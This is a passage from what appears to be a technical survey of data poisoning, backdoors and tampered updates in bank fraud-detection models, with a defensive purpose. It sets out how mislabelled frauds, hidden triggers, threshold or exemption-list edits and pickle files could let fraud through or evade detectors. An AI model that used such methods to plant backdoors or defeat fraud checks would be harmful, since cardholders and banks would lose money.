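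It would also be a little surprising if 114 records shifted a whole model trained on hundreds of thousands. They did carry extra weight because they were recent. The detectors weighted each transfer by *e*<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>, where *t* is its age and *k* is half a year, so a new transfer counted 2.7 times as much as one from six months earlier. The records could also have had a local effect, as in the cell of 200 payments. A proper test would compare a frozen model, a model retrained with the thief's payments labelled correctly, and one retrained with the false labels. The difference between the two retrained models would be the effect of poisoning.

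Later work from the same university leaves this open. Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* built on an early version of the attack, again with weekly and two-weekly retraining. With partial knowledge, the rate at which the thief was detected was between 0% and 50%, compared with always above 58% in the earlier version. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the thief took between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through domestic transfers, but only €70,000 to €175,000 through foreign ones, which look more suspicious. Biarese tested five further algorithms against detectors retrained every two weeks. The thief stole far less with those that relied on a model's gradients than with the others, unless the thief had full knowledge.

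The sums do not carry over to card payments in shops. The average accepted transfer was roughly €500 to €3,900, depending on the detector and strategy, and few people spend that much at a till. A thief using a card in a shop also has no malware on the victim's computer to study earlier payments. Most importantly, in the simulation only the detector could stop the thefts, and no victim noticed thousands of euros missing in two months. Real cardholders would notice and report some of the thefts, which would correct the labels the poisoning depends on. The way false labels enter the training data should still carry over, since card issuers also treat unreported payments as legitimate.

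### Practising on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training as a defence. The bank takes real legitimate transfers and keeps their amount and time, which a careful thief can imitate. It changes the details that a thief can't easily match, such as the receiving account and the internet connection. It then scores these artificial frauds with a provisional model, labels the ones the model misses as fraud, and retrains with them, so that the final model learns from stealthy frauds before a real thief tries any.

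The next table repeats the attack by a thief who knows nothing about the detector, with the defence in place.

| Detector | Money stolen | Change | Victims protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active learning | €49,500 | −6% | 87% |
| Random forest | €3,800 | −93% | 99% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | €1,300 | −99% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | €63,000 | −75% | 90% |
| Neural network | €113,900 | −57% | 81% |
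| Support vector machine | €25,000 | −91% | 97% |

These gains are large, especially for gradient-boosted trees, which payment companies use. A thief with full knowledge of both the detector and the defence still escaped detection almost completely, but stole 24% to 76% less on average because the thief found fewer transfers that would pass.

Active learning is the exception. With it, losses to one attack strategy rose by 32%, and by up to 39% in some runs with weekly retraining. This may be chance. Losses also rose or fell by tens of percent with other defences that the researchers considered ineffective, and they attributed those changes to the choice of victims. Three runs per setting are enough to distinguish a fall of 99% from noise, but probably not a rise of 32%.

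The defence increased false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. The bank that catches 800 frauds per million payments and raises 1,998 false alarms would then raise between 2,265 and 3,651. If recall stayed the same, its precision would fall from 29% to between 26% and 18%. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how likely the bank thinks such an attack is, and there is little evidence on which to base that estimate.

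The defence also works mainly against first attempts. It blocks many of them, but once a fraud against a customer has gone through, the detector is much worse at catching later ones. The defence also needs a set of past payments that the bank can trust to be free of such frauds. A card issuer would have to adapt the method, because a payment at a till has no receiving account or home internet connection to alter. It could perhaps vary the shop, the town or the distance from the last purchase instead, but none of these experiments tested that.

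### Poisoning studies on card data

Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks on Credit Card Fraud*, used the same 2013 European card-payment dataset as Fok and colleagues. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training examples and 15% of the legitimate ones by changing labels at random, changing strategically chosen labels, or planting a backdoor. Strategic label changes did the most damage. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple models, fell to a PR-AUC of 0.62, while a random forest with a backdoor still reached 0.89.

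The ranking of the attacks is plausible, but the experiment shows little about what outsiders could do, because the researchers changed the labels directly. In a dataset of this size, 15% of the legitimate payments is tens of thousands of records, hundreds of times as many as the simulated thief in Italy got into the training data. Someone who can edit that many labels has access to the bank's database and would probably have easier ways to steal.

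Recent surveys suggest the gap is general. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes how disguised frauds could shift a fraud model's decisions, but its examples of label poisoning include stock-price prediction and insurance fraud, not card payments. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists attacks on continually updated systems, such as fraud detection, as a topic for future work. For now, the bank-transfer experiments are the best evidence on the retraining loop.

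### Filtering the training data

A bank could try to remove poisoned payments before training. The usual approach, called data sanitisation, discards examples that look abnormal. One simple filter calculates the centre μ<sub>*y*</sub> of all examples with label *y* and gives each example the score

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − μ<sub>*y*</sub>‖,

its distance from the centre of its class. The bank then drops, say, the most distant 5% of each class.

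This works against careless attackers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this general kind, and none of the existing attacks they tried got past them. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. To evade filters that look for isolated points, they placed poisoned examples close together so that each had near neighbours. For other filters, they chose the most harmful examples within the permitted limits. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

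Their attacker had big advantages, including knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were linear and trained on text. Three per cent is also far more than a few thieves could add to a large issuer's records. The result therefore does not predict how much poisoning would damage a card fraud model, but it does mean that a filter's success against attacks not designed to evade it is poor evidence of security.

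A more basic problem is that thieves make fraudulent payments resemble the customer's normal spending to get past the fraud model, so a filter that removes unusual payments will leave them in. Paladini and colleagues found this when they tested two anomaly filters, one based on an autoencoder and one on distances to neighbouring payments. Against a thief without knowledge of the detector, the change in losses ranged from −19% to +46%, with no consistent benefit.

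Filters can also remove payments the model needs to learn from. A model trained without rare but honest purchases, such as wedding rings, is likely to raise more false alarms about them. Unusual frauds in the data may be the first examples of a new method, and those are the examples the bank most needs to keep.

An alternative is to check some payments by hand and build a trusted subset. Random checks are a poor way to find rare poison. If 114 of 475,767 payments are mislabelled frauds, checking 1,000 at random finds one or more of them with a probability of only about 21%. But a bank can look where it matters, for instance at groups of payments whose scores fall sharply after retraining. In the cell from the earlier example, 60 of the 220 payments recorded as legitimate are really frauds. If investigators phone the cardholders behind ten of those 220 and get honest answers, they will find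 at least one fraud with a probability of about

1 − (160 / 220)<sup>10</sup> = 96%.

The payments used to set the threshold need checking as well as those used for training. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) presents a detector for networks of connected accounts that learns only from examples assumed to be legitimate. The researchers mixed frauds into both its training data and the data used to set its threshold. At the natural rate of 1% to 2%, this made little difference. At 10%, detection of one kind of disguised fraud fell from 80.5% to 39.0% on one dataset, though it stayed at about 66% on another. On the affected dataset, false positives also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%, but how well the detector ranked frauds above legitimate accounts overall did not change. This suggests that much of the damage came from the threshold moving too high, which is easier to repair than a corrupted model.

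### Limiting the influence of one source

If a filter can't tell which payments are poisoned, the bank can at least limit how much any card, account or merchant contributes to training. For a merchant with *n* payments in a cell and a cap of *c*, each payment could receive the weight

*w* = min(1, *c* / *n*),

so that the merchant never counts for more than *c* payments.

Suppose all 60 mislabelled frauds in the example came from one dishonest merchant, while the other 200 payments came from many shops that stay below the cap. With *c* = 10, the 60 frauds count as ten and the score is 40 / 210, or 19.0%, so the bank continues to decline such payments. Two such merchants would lower the score to 18.2%, still just above the threshold, and three would lower it to 17.4%, which is below the threshold. Poisoning is still possible with the cap, but it takes three merchants instead of one.

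Caps on accounts would have done little in the Italian simulation, where each victim contributed only two to four poisoned payments on average. A gang with thousands of stolen cards could also use each one just once. Caps on merchants look more promising for shop payments, because opening a merchant account takes more effort than buying a card number. But a large supermarket chain legitimately accounts for a big share of payments, so a flat cap would make the model worse at judging its customers' payments. A bank might therefore apply strict caps only to new merchants. None of the studies discussed here tested such caps on payment data, so the case for them is based only on reasoning.

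Koh and colleagues found that increasing regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, can make a linear model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it reduces the effect of any single example. The model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples as exceptions, so its boundary may shift for the rest of the data.

### Waiting for labels to mature

A "legitimate" label is less reliable one hour after a purchase than after three months without a dispute, so a bank can leave recent payments out of training until most disputes have had time to arrive.

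In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a bank blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour and 30% within a day. If cardholders report the 60 frauds in the example at the same rate, their bank will know of about one after an hour, and the cell's score will still be below 16%. After a day it will know of 18, the score will be 58 / 260, or 22%, and the poisoning will have failed. On these figures, waiting a day would be enough to stop a crude attack.

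However, the figures only cover frauds that were discovered. If a cardholder never notices a small fraudulent purchase, it stays labelled as legitimate however long the bank waits. Waiting also deprives the model of recent examples, because training only on payments that are at least 120 days old leaves out all newer frauds.

As a compromise, the bank could use fraud reports at once and wait only before labelling a payment as legitimate. It would then have to correct for the legitimate payments missing from the most recent weeks of training data, for example by estimating how many there were. Without this correction, those weeks would contain only frauds, and the model would learn that anything new is suspicious. The compromise would also leave the bank more exposed to false disputes.

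When a late report arrives, the bank should correct the old record as well as block the card. If it trains each new model from scratch on corrected data, the effect of the false label disappears at the next retraining. If it only adjusts the previous model using the newest payments, some of the effect may remain.

### When banks train a model together

Banks that cannot share customers' payments can still train a common model through federated learning. A central server sends the current model to every bank, each bank trains it on its own payments, and the banks send back only the resulting changes to the parameters. The server combines the changes and starts again. In the notation of Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*,

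θ<sup>*t*+1</sup> = θ<sup>*t*</sup> + η · Agg(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where θ<sup>*t*</sup> is the model in round *t*, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the change from bank *i*, η is the step size and Agg is the rule for combining the changes.

If Agg is a plain average, a single malicious participant can move the result anywhere. Suppose four banks propose to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth, which an attacker controls, proposes −21. The average is −3.4. Robust rules limit the damage. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 0.97. A third rule, Krum, compares each bank's complete set of changes with its nearest neighbours and selects the set that is closest to them.

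Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated 20 institutions, five of which reversed their changes to the shared model and doubled them. The measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model.

| Training method | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| Plain average, all institutions honest | 0.722 |
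| Plain average, five malicious | 0.030 |
| Trimmed mean, five malicious | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise, five malicious | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean restored some of the model's performance, but far from all of it. The last row matters because banks may want to add random noise to their changes so that nobody can reconstruct customers' data from them, and that noise also makes honest changes harder to distinguish from malicious ones. The data were artificial and about 30% of the examples were positive, compared with perhaps 0.1% of card payments, so the order of the rows is more informative than the numbers.

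Robust rules rely on most participants being honest. The operator of a trimmed mean must also guess in advance how many are not, and in Nayak's simulation the method broke down as the malicious share approached the 30% that it trimmed from each end. Fang and colleagues explain that differences between honest banks also weaken these rules. If one bank serves students and another serves companies, their honest changes differ widely. Suppose four honest banks propose 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8, with a median of 1.0. A malicious fifth bank can propose 0.2, the same value as the first, and pull the median down to 0.6. To counter this, Fang and colleagues add several copies of a change that lies far from the extremes before taking the median or trimmed mean. This performed better than existing rules in their tests, but it also relies on an honest majority.

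Poisoning through ordinary payments could undermine that assumption even if every bank is honest. If criminals use cards from many issuers in the same way and their frauds go unreported, every bank unknowingly trains on false labels and proposes a similar change. A robust rule would miss this because it is designed to detect participants whose changes differ from the rest.

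## Backdoors in models trained on transaction tables

Poisoning without a trigger changes the scores of a whole kind of payment, so a bank may notice that it is accepting more fraud of that kind. A backdoor changes the scores only of payments that carry the trigger and leaves other scores roughly the same.

A decision tree can store such a rule in a single extra branch. In the earlier example, the cell of 200 evening purchases in electronics shops had a score of 20%, above the bank's threshold of 18%. If the training data also contains 60 payments of the same kind that are all recorded as legitimate and share a combination of values found nowhere else, training may split these 60 into their own cell with a score of 0%. The old cell keeps its 200 payments and its score of 20%, so the bank still declines ordinary purchases of this kind but accepts any fraud that carries the combination. In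 a neural network, the rule is spread over many parameters, but the effect is the same.

Before installing a new model, a bank normally tests it on past payments that it kept out of training. This test rarely reveals a backdoor. If one payment in a million carries the trigger by chance, a test set of 100,000 payments has only about a 10% chance of containing one. That payment is almost certainly legitimate, so the model is correct when the backdoor makes it classify the payment as legitimate. The test shows an error only if a payment with the trigger is also fraudulent. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the chance that the test set contains such a payment is about 0.01%.

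### Two measures and a missing baseline

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. It should stay close to that of a model without the backdoor. The attack success rate is

(triggered frauds classed as legitimate) / (all triggered frauds).

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both mislead when fraud is rare. Like any accuracy figure for fraud models, clean accuracy can be high even if the model misses most frauds, so a bank should compare recall and precision instead. The attack success rate should be compared with the share of frauds the model misses without a trigger. A model with 80% recall already misses 20% of frauds, so a success rate of 20% would mean that the backdoor had no effect.

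*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) distinguishes three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can add poisoned records to the training data, change the training code so that it alters some of the data, or edit the parameters of a finished model. A hash comparison can expose only an edit to the parameters, and only if the edit was made after the bank approved the file.

### Experiments on tables

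Most research on backdoors has used images. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of backdoors in models trained on tables. It tests three transformers (neural networks that weigh the relations between features) on data about forest cover, particle physics, astronomy and loans. It assumes an attacker who can alter training records but does not know the model.

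Changing one feature was usually enough for the attack to work. When the new value was outside the feature's normal range, success rates approached 100% at low poisoning rates, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed. In one case, on the forest data, altering 37 records (0.01% of the training set) was enough. Combining three values that were each common but never occurred together also worked, though it required altering up to 3% of the data. The attacks were effective on XGBoost as well, a widely used version of gradient-boosted trees, where most reached a 100% success rate.

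In one variant, the attacker left all labels correct and put the trigger only into records that already belonged to the desired class. The attack's success rate exceeded 90% in most experiments, but on the two datasets with two classes it needed about twice as many poisoned records as the version with false labels. A backdoor in a payment fraud model therefore does not strictly require mislabelled frauds.

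The baseline is also missing for the physics data. Pleiter and colleagues note that the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for most records with the three common values, so the high success rate is weak evidence that the attack worked.

CatBack extended the attack to categorical features, such as job type, and tested it on XGBoost and three neural networks. One of the five datasets was the 2013 set of European card payments that Fok and colleagues had used. The attacker designed the trigger on a neural network, without access to the XGBoost model, and poisoned 2% of the training data. XGBoost then classified 97% to 100% of triggered records as the attacker intended, depending on the dataset. A much cruder trigger of random values worked just as well against XGBoost, so a bank can't count on the attack being difficult. Tajalli and colleagues also gave poisoned data to Google's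 Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains models automatically. Success rates were again 97% to 100%, and the service issued no warning.

The card-payment results provide almost no evidence about whether a thief could use the backdoor to get fraudulent payments past the model. When the attacker's goal was to have payments classed as legitimate, the success rates at 1% poisoning were 99.86% to 99.98%. But the paper's formula counts all triggered records, including those that were already legitimate. If the test followed that formula, a model that ignored the trigger completely would have scored about 99.8%. The attack also chose the records to poison at random, so only about five of the 2,848 poisoned records would have been frauds, and the model had little chance to learn that the trigger outweighs signs of fraud.

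The opposite attack, which makes the model flag legitimate payments as fraud, does not have this problem. XGBoost flagged 99.93% of the triggered payments, so boosted trees can learn a trigger from card data. However, there were almost six times as many poisoned records (2,848) as real frauds (492), and a bank would notice such a sudden rise in its recorded fraud rate.

### Adding a backdoor to boosted trees and deleting it

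Some operators update an existing model with new data instead of retraining it from scratch. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for boosted trees. The software stores running totals for the possible splits in each tree. When new records arrive, it adds their contribution to the totals and rebuilds a branch only if another split is now clearly better. To delete records, it subtracts their contribution and checks the splits again.

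One experiment used a backdoor to test whether deletion works. The researchers first trained a clean model, then added poisoned records, and then deleted those records. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage.

| Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned records added | Poisoned records deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (Optdigits) | 8.91% | 100% | 9.69% |
| Handwritten digits (Pendigits) | 3.97% | 100% | 5.55% |
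| Letters | 1.38% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Forest cover | 47.83% | 100% | 51.71% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The 47.83% for the clean forest model presumably reflects the share of records that already belonged to the target class, so the fall to 51.71% means the backdoor was almost completely removed.

None of these datasets concerns payments, but many fraud teams use this type of model. A single routine update was enough to add the backdoor, so a bank that screens its data only before a full retraining would miss it. The removal worked because Lin and colleagues knew exactly which records were poisoned. A bank would have to find them first, and it could delete them only if it had recorded which payments went into which model.

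### Models that read labelled examples when they predict

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, need no training on the bank's own data. The operator gives the model a table of labelled examples, called the context, along with the record to be classified, and the model infers the record's label from the examples. An attacker who can change the context can therefore change decisions without waiting for the model to be retrained.

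In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, that were used to tell malicious network traffic from harmless traffic. They put a trigger into 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classed 95.9% of malicious traffic containing the trigger as harmless, and TabICL classed 99.7% as harmless. With 40 poisoned rows, both models misclassified all of it. Even with 400, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99.8%.

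Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, offer a likely explanation for the first model. They found that an earlier version of TabPFN behaves approximately as if it took a weighted vote among the context rows,

P(legitimate | *x*) ≈ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) · [row *i* is labelled legitimate],

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the weights *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) sum to 1 and are largest for the rows most similar to *x*. A few rows usually get most of the weight. If a triggered record resembles the ten poisoned rows more than any others, those ten can decide the vote against 1,990. TabICL behaves differently, according to Biloš and colleagues: it compares a record with the average of each class. Ten rows barely move an average over about a thousand, so they probably also affect how the model represents the triggered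 record in the first place.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested a much weaker attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class did no systematic harm, though other ways of choosing rows might work better for the attacker.

The trigger in the successful attack was conspicuous because it set features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would catch. Half the examples in the context were also malicious, whereas 2,000 randomly chosen card payments would contain about two frauds. XGBoost was unaffected only because it was trained on clean data as a control, so the result does not suggest that boosted trees are safer. Nothing in the published descriptions of Visa's, Mastercard's or Ant International's models suggests that they read labelled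 examples in this way. A bank that adopted a model that does would have to guard the table of examples as carefully as the model file.

### Whether the threat reaches the till

A trigger is useful only if someone can reproduce it on the day of the fraud. In the experiments, the attacker could set almost any feature. A thief in a shop can in practice choose only the shop, the time and, within the limits of the shop's prices, the amount, as with evasion. Changing the card's history would take further payments, each of which might get the card blocked. The trigger on the European card data doesn't correspond to anything a thief could do at a till, because most of the features in that dataset are anonymised mixtures.

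A dishonest merchant has more control, since the merchant enters the amounts, decides when to submit them, and operates a terminal whose ID is sent with every payment. But frauds that all pass through one merchant are easier to trace. The way the bank prepares its features also affects which triggers can work. For example, if it rounds amounts to the nearest €10 before scoring, no trigger can depend on the cents.

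The attacker also has to get triggered payments into the training data. Unreported frauds are one source. In the Italian simulation, they made up 0.012% to 0.024% of the transfers when the thief lacked full knowledge, more than the 0.01% that was enough in the most favourable of Pleiter and colleagues' experiments. This comparison favours the attacker, because the Italian thief chose transfers that would get past the detector, and making them carry a trigger as well would be harder. Large issuers also have far more data. If the share of triggered payments is what matters, 0.01% of 100 million payments is 10,000 payments. If the triggered payments only need to fill a small cell of their own, as in the decision-tree example, the number could be much lower. No experiment on real card data has settled which of these applies.

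Attackers can also create poisoned records through genuine purchases, because the variant with correct labels requires no fraud. This costs them the price of the goods and leaves a trail of real cards and customers. Employees, contractors and data suppliers who can write to the training tables are in the best position to insert a backdoor. They could change many records at once and use features that no customer can influence, although an accomplice would still have to reproduce the trigger at the till.

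Using a backdoor may also remove it, because cardholders report many of the triggered frauds and the bank then adds them to the training data with the correct label. In the cell of 60 poisoned payments, *n* reported frauds raise the score to *n* / (60 + *n*). Fourteen reports raise it to 18.9%, which is above the threshold, so the next model trained on these labels declines the payments. A thief would therefore have to use the backdoor sparingly or take a lot of money between two retrainings. This protection works only if the bank retrains with the new reports, and only after the first losses.

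### Looking for a backdoor

The simplest check is to search the training data for unusual records. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common outlier detectors on census data with 520 poisoned records. Isolation Forest found none of them, while DBSCAN found 94 but also wrongly flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean records. Such filters are still worth running because they should catch triggers with impossible values, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

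Spectral methods instead examine the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Poisoned records may look ordinary as inputs yet produce similar, unusual activations, because the network has learned to respond to the trigger. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most, scores each training record by how far it lies along that direction, and removes the highest-scoring ones. It was the best of three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tested, but it mostly failed when they adapted the trigger to look more like the target class. Against CatBack it failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers supplied the share of poisoned data. Another activation-based method, Beatrix, detected none of the CatBack backdoors.

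Trigger search works without the training data. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs of every kind to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method reports a probable backdoor. This is less reliable on tables because a single important feature can legitimately change the prediction. In the forest data, for example, high elevation values made even a clean model predict the same class almost every time. In a fraud model, lowering every amount to €1 might have a similar effect.

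With only two classes, the usual form of the test can't work at all. It measures how far each class's value lies from the median, in units of the median distance. Two values always lie equally far from their median, so after the standard scaling both get a score of

1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67,

whatever the model contains. The alarm threshold is 2. On the card data, the scores for CatBack were indeed 0.66 to 0.67 with the backdoor and 0.67 to 0.69 without it. The failure of Neural Cleanse there shows that the test was unsuitable for fraud models and says nothing about how well CatBack hides.

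### Removing one without finding the poisoned records

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, because some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then briefly retrains the network on clean records. In Pleiter and colleagues' test on the forest data, it cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. They had to remove about half the neurons in the relevant layers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate and so doesn't know when to stop pruning.

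CatBack often survived this treatment. On the card data, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15% in one transformer, about the rate at which a clean model would flag payments, but stayed at 91.49% in another. A bank could not rely on the treatment, because the result depends on the choice of network and the bank has no way to verify it.

Retraining from scratch on clean data is more dependable because the new model isn't trained on the poisoned records, but it is difficult to know which data is clean. Routine retraining on recent payments does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues shifted part of the training data to imitate drift and trained again, the attack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% in one type of network but stayed at 99% and 92% in another.

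There is much less evidence on boosted trees. Neither group tested a defence that looks inside them. Boosted trees have no neurons to prune or activations to compare, but people can read them. An analyst could list the branches that push scores strongly towards "legitimate" but that hardly any payments reach in other months, then check the training records behind them. Requiring, say, at least 500 payments in every final cell would also make it harder for 60 poisoned payments to get their own cell. However, rare but honest purchases produce similar branches, and rare kinds of fraud need small cells. Both measures are plausible but still need testing.

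### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better detectors may not solve the problem when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan model. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

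| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of neural network with one hidden layer |
| What the tester may examine | The model's answers | The answers, all parameters and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
| After seeing a triggered input | Outsiders still cannot make a new one | Outsiders can make as many as they like |

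In the first result, the altered model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, however many inputs they try. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it.

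The theorem covers any classifier, but it matters less for card payments because a shopper can't enter enough information at a till to carry a signature. A signature takes up several hundred bits. An amount below €1,000 has 99,999 possible values, or about 17 bits, and the bank could try them all. A weaker secret rule would fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would stay hidden.

In the second result, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. Even someone with full access to the model can't detect the tampering without solving the underlying mathematical problem. The proof does not cover boosted trees or the large networks that payment companies now use. A bank that outsources training could guard against such tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof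 that the contractor used them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a malicious trainer can build a network that further training by gradient descent does not change. A bank therefore can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor from a supplier's model. One remedy that doesn't require detecting the backdoor is to average the model's scores over slightly altered copies of each input. For a payment of €349.17, the bank might average the scores for many amounts within a few euros of it. This would weaken a trigger hidden in the cents but not one that depends on the choice of shop, and averaging over too wide a range would make the model less accurate.

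The theorem does not extend to every backdoor planted through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit for attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned records. Such an attack can succeed only if ordinary training can learn the rule from those records. A defender with full access to the model and equal numbers of labelled triggered and untriggered inputs could then use the same training to learn the rule. Experiments on language models agreed with this. However, a bank has no labelled examples of triggered inputs until it has recognised some triggered frauds, and Kaneko does not claim that these examples are easy to get.

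A defender may sometimes not need examples. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can in some cases weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the model's answers. The methods depend on mathematical regularities in the true labels. Fraud labels probably lack these regularities, because they depend on what thieves decide to do and what cardholders report.

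## Tampered model updates: what can be altered, and what past incidents show

An attacker who can change a model update can choose the result directly, often without altering the model's parameters, whereas one who poisons training data can't be sure the next model will learn the intended behavior.

### What a model package contains

To turn a payment into a decision, a server needs the model's parameters, the code that calculates the features, tables that turn categories such as merchant types into numbers, and the values to use when a feature is missing. The update package holds all of these, along with the threshold and other settings, such as an exemption list of merchants or cards that skip the check.

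Changing the threshold can have exactly the same effect as changing the model. Boosted trees add up to a sum *z*, which a formula converts into the score 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The bank declines a payment if the score exceeds the threshold *t*, which is the same as

*z* > ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

The right-hand side is −1.52 at a threshold of 18% and −0.85 at 30%. Raising the threshold from 18% to 30% therefore leads to the same decisions as subtracting 0.67 from the sum for every payment, but only the subtraction changes the model's parameters.

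A small edit to a feature calculation can do more targeted damage. Suppose a card has made three purchases in the past hour, and the trees give its next payment a sum of −1, of which +2 comes from those three purchases. The score is 27%, so the bank declines the payment. If someone changes "hour" to "minute" in the feature code, the count will usually be zero. The sum then drops to −3 and the score to 5%, and the bank accepts the payment. This edit would benefit thieves who use a stolen card several times in quick succession.

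Tampering with exemption lists is cruder. If 50 of the 1,000 frauds per million payments at the bank with 80% recall happen at one merchant, exempting that merchant lets through the 40 that the model would have caught. Overall recall falls only from 80% to 76%, which could pass for an ordinary bad month. Accomplices could then bring more stolen cards to the same shop.

A file check misses such changes if the signature doesn't cover these settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the same weakness in openly shared AI models. Publishers often sign only some of the files, such as the parameters, so an attacker can change the templates, wrapper code and metadata without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

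### Where a change could enter

A new model passes through several systems before it scores a payment. The model registry stores finished versions, the build server assembles the package, and the distribution server delivers it. A terminal-management system sends software and settings to terminals in shops. A successful attack always breaks behavioural integrity, so the table shows which other kind of integrity, if any, also fails.

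| Where | Access the attacker needs | Other integrity that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and its libraries | An account that can change the code, or control of an outside library | Training |
| Data store | Write access to payments or labels | Training |
| Model registry | An account that can replace or rename versions | File |
| Build server | An account that can start or change a build | Training |
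| Signing key | The key, or permission to request signatures | File, though the signature is valid |
| Distribution server | Write access to the server | File |
| Terminal-management system | An operator's account at the acquirer or terminal maker | File, on the terminals |
| Device memory | Administrator rights on the running machine | None; the stored file is unchanged |

If the bank signs the model update at the end of the build, checking the signature will expose a later swap in the registry, but not anything an intruder added before or during the build. An attacker who controls only the distribution server can't forge a signature, but could deliver an old version that the bank once signed (a rollback attack).

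Changes in memory are hard to find because the file on disk still matches its hash. They usually disappear when the machine restarts, so the attacker would have to make them again. An intruder in a terminal-management system could change floor limits and other fixed rules, but not a fraud model that runs on a server.

An attacker can use outside libraries to tamper with a model without any access to the bank. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, write that building a model involves datasets, the model's source code, machine-learning frameworks and sometimes an already trained model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds hardware drivers and other system software. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, present attacks in which innocuous-looking library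 code targets the model itself. These attacks exploit weaknesses of Python, the language of most machine-learning software. Python lets one library replace another's functions while a program runs, so even a library with no role in fraud scoring could in principle alter how a model trains.

### Model files that run code

Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions. Whoever writes the file can include a call unrelated to the model, and the program will execute it while loading the file, before the model scores any payments. Chainguard, a software-security company, gives the example of a data scientist who loads downloaded model weights and thereby lets attackers into a production database.

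Safer formats contain only data. Safetensors, a format for neural networks, stores blocks of numbers with a description of their shapes. XGBoost can save its trees as JSON, a plain text format. The loading program then rebuilds the model with its own code. This removes the easiest way to take over the server, although a malformed file might still exploit a bug in the loading program. These formats don't protect against a backdoor in the model, and the feature calculations usually remain code. A bank that wants to convert its old pickle files should use an isolated machine, since it has to load them first.

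### Attacks on machine-learning packages

In 2026 attackers repeatedly got malicious code into well-known AI packages on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their libraries. Two of the attacks hit LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to language models.

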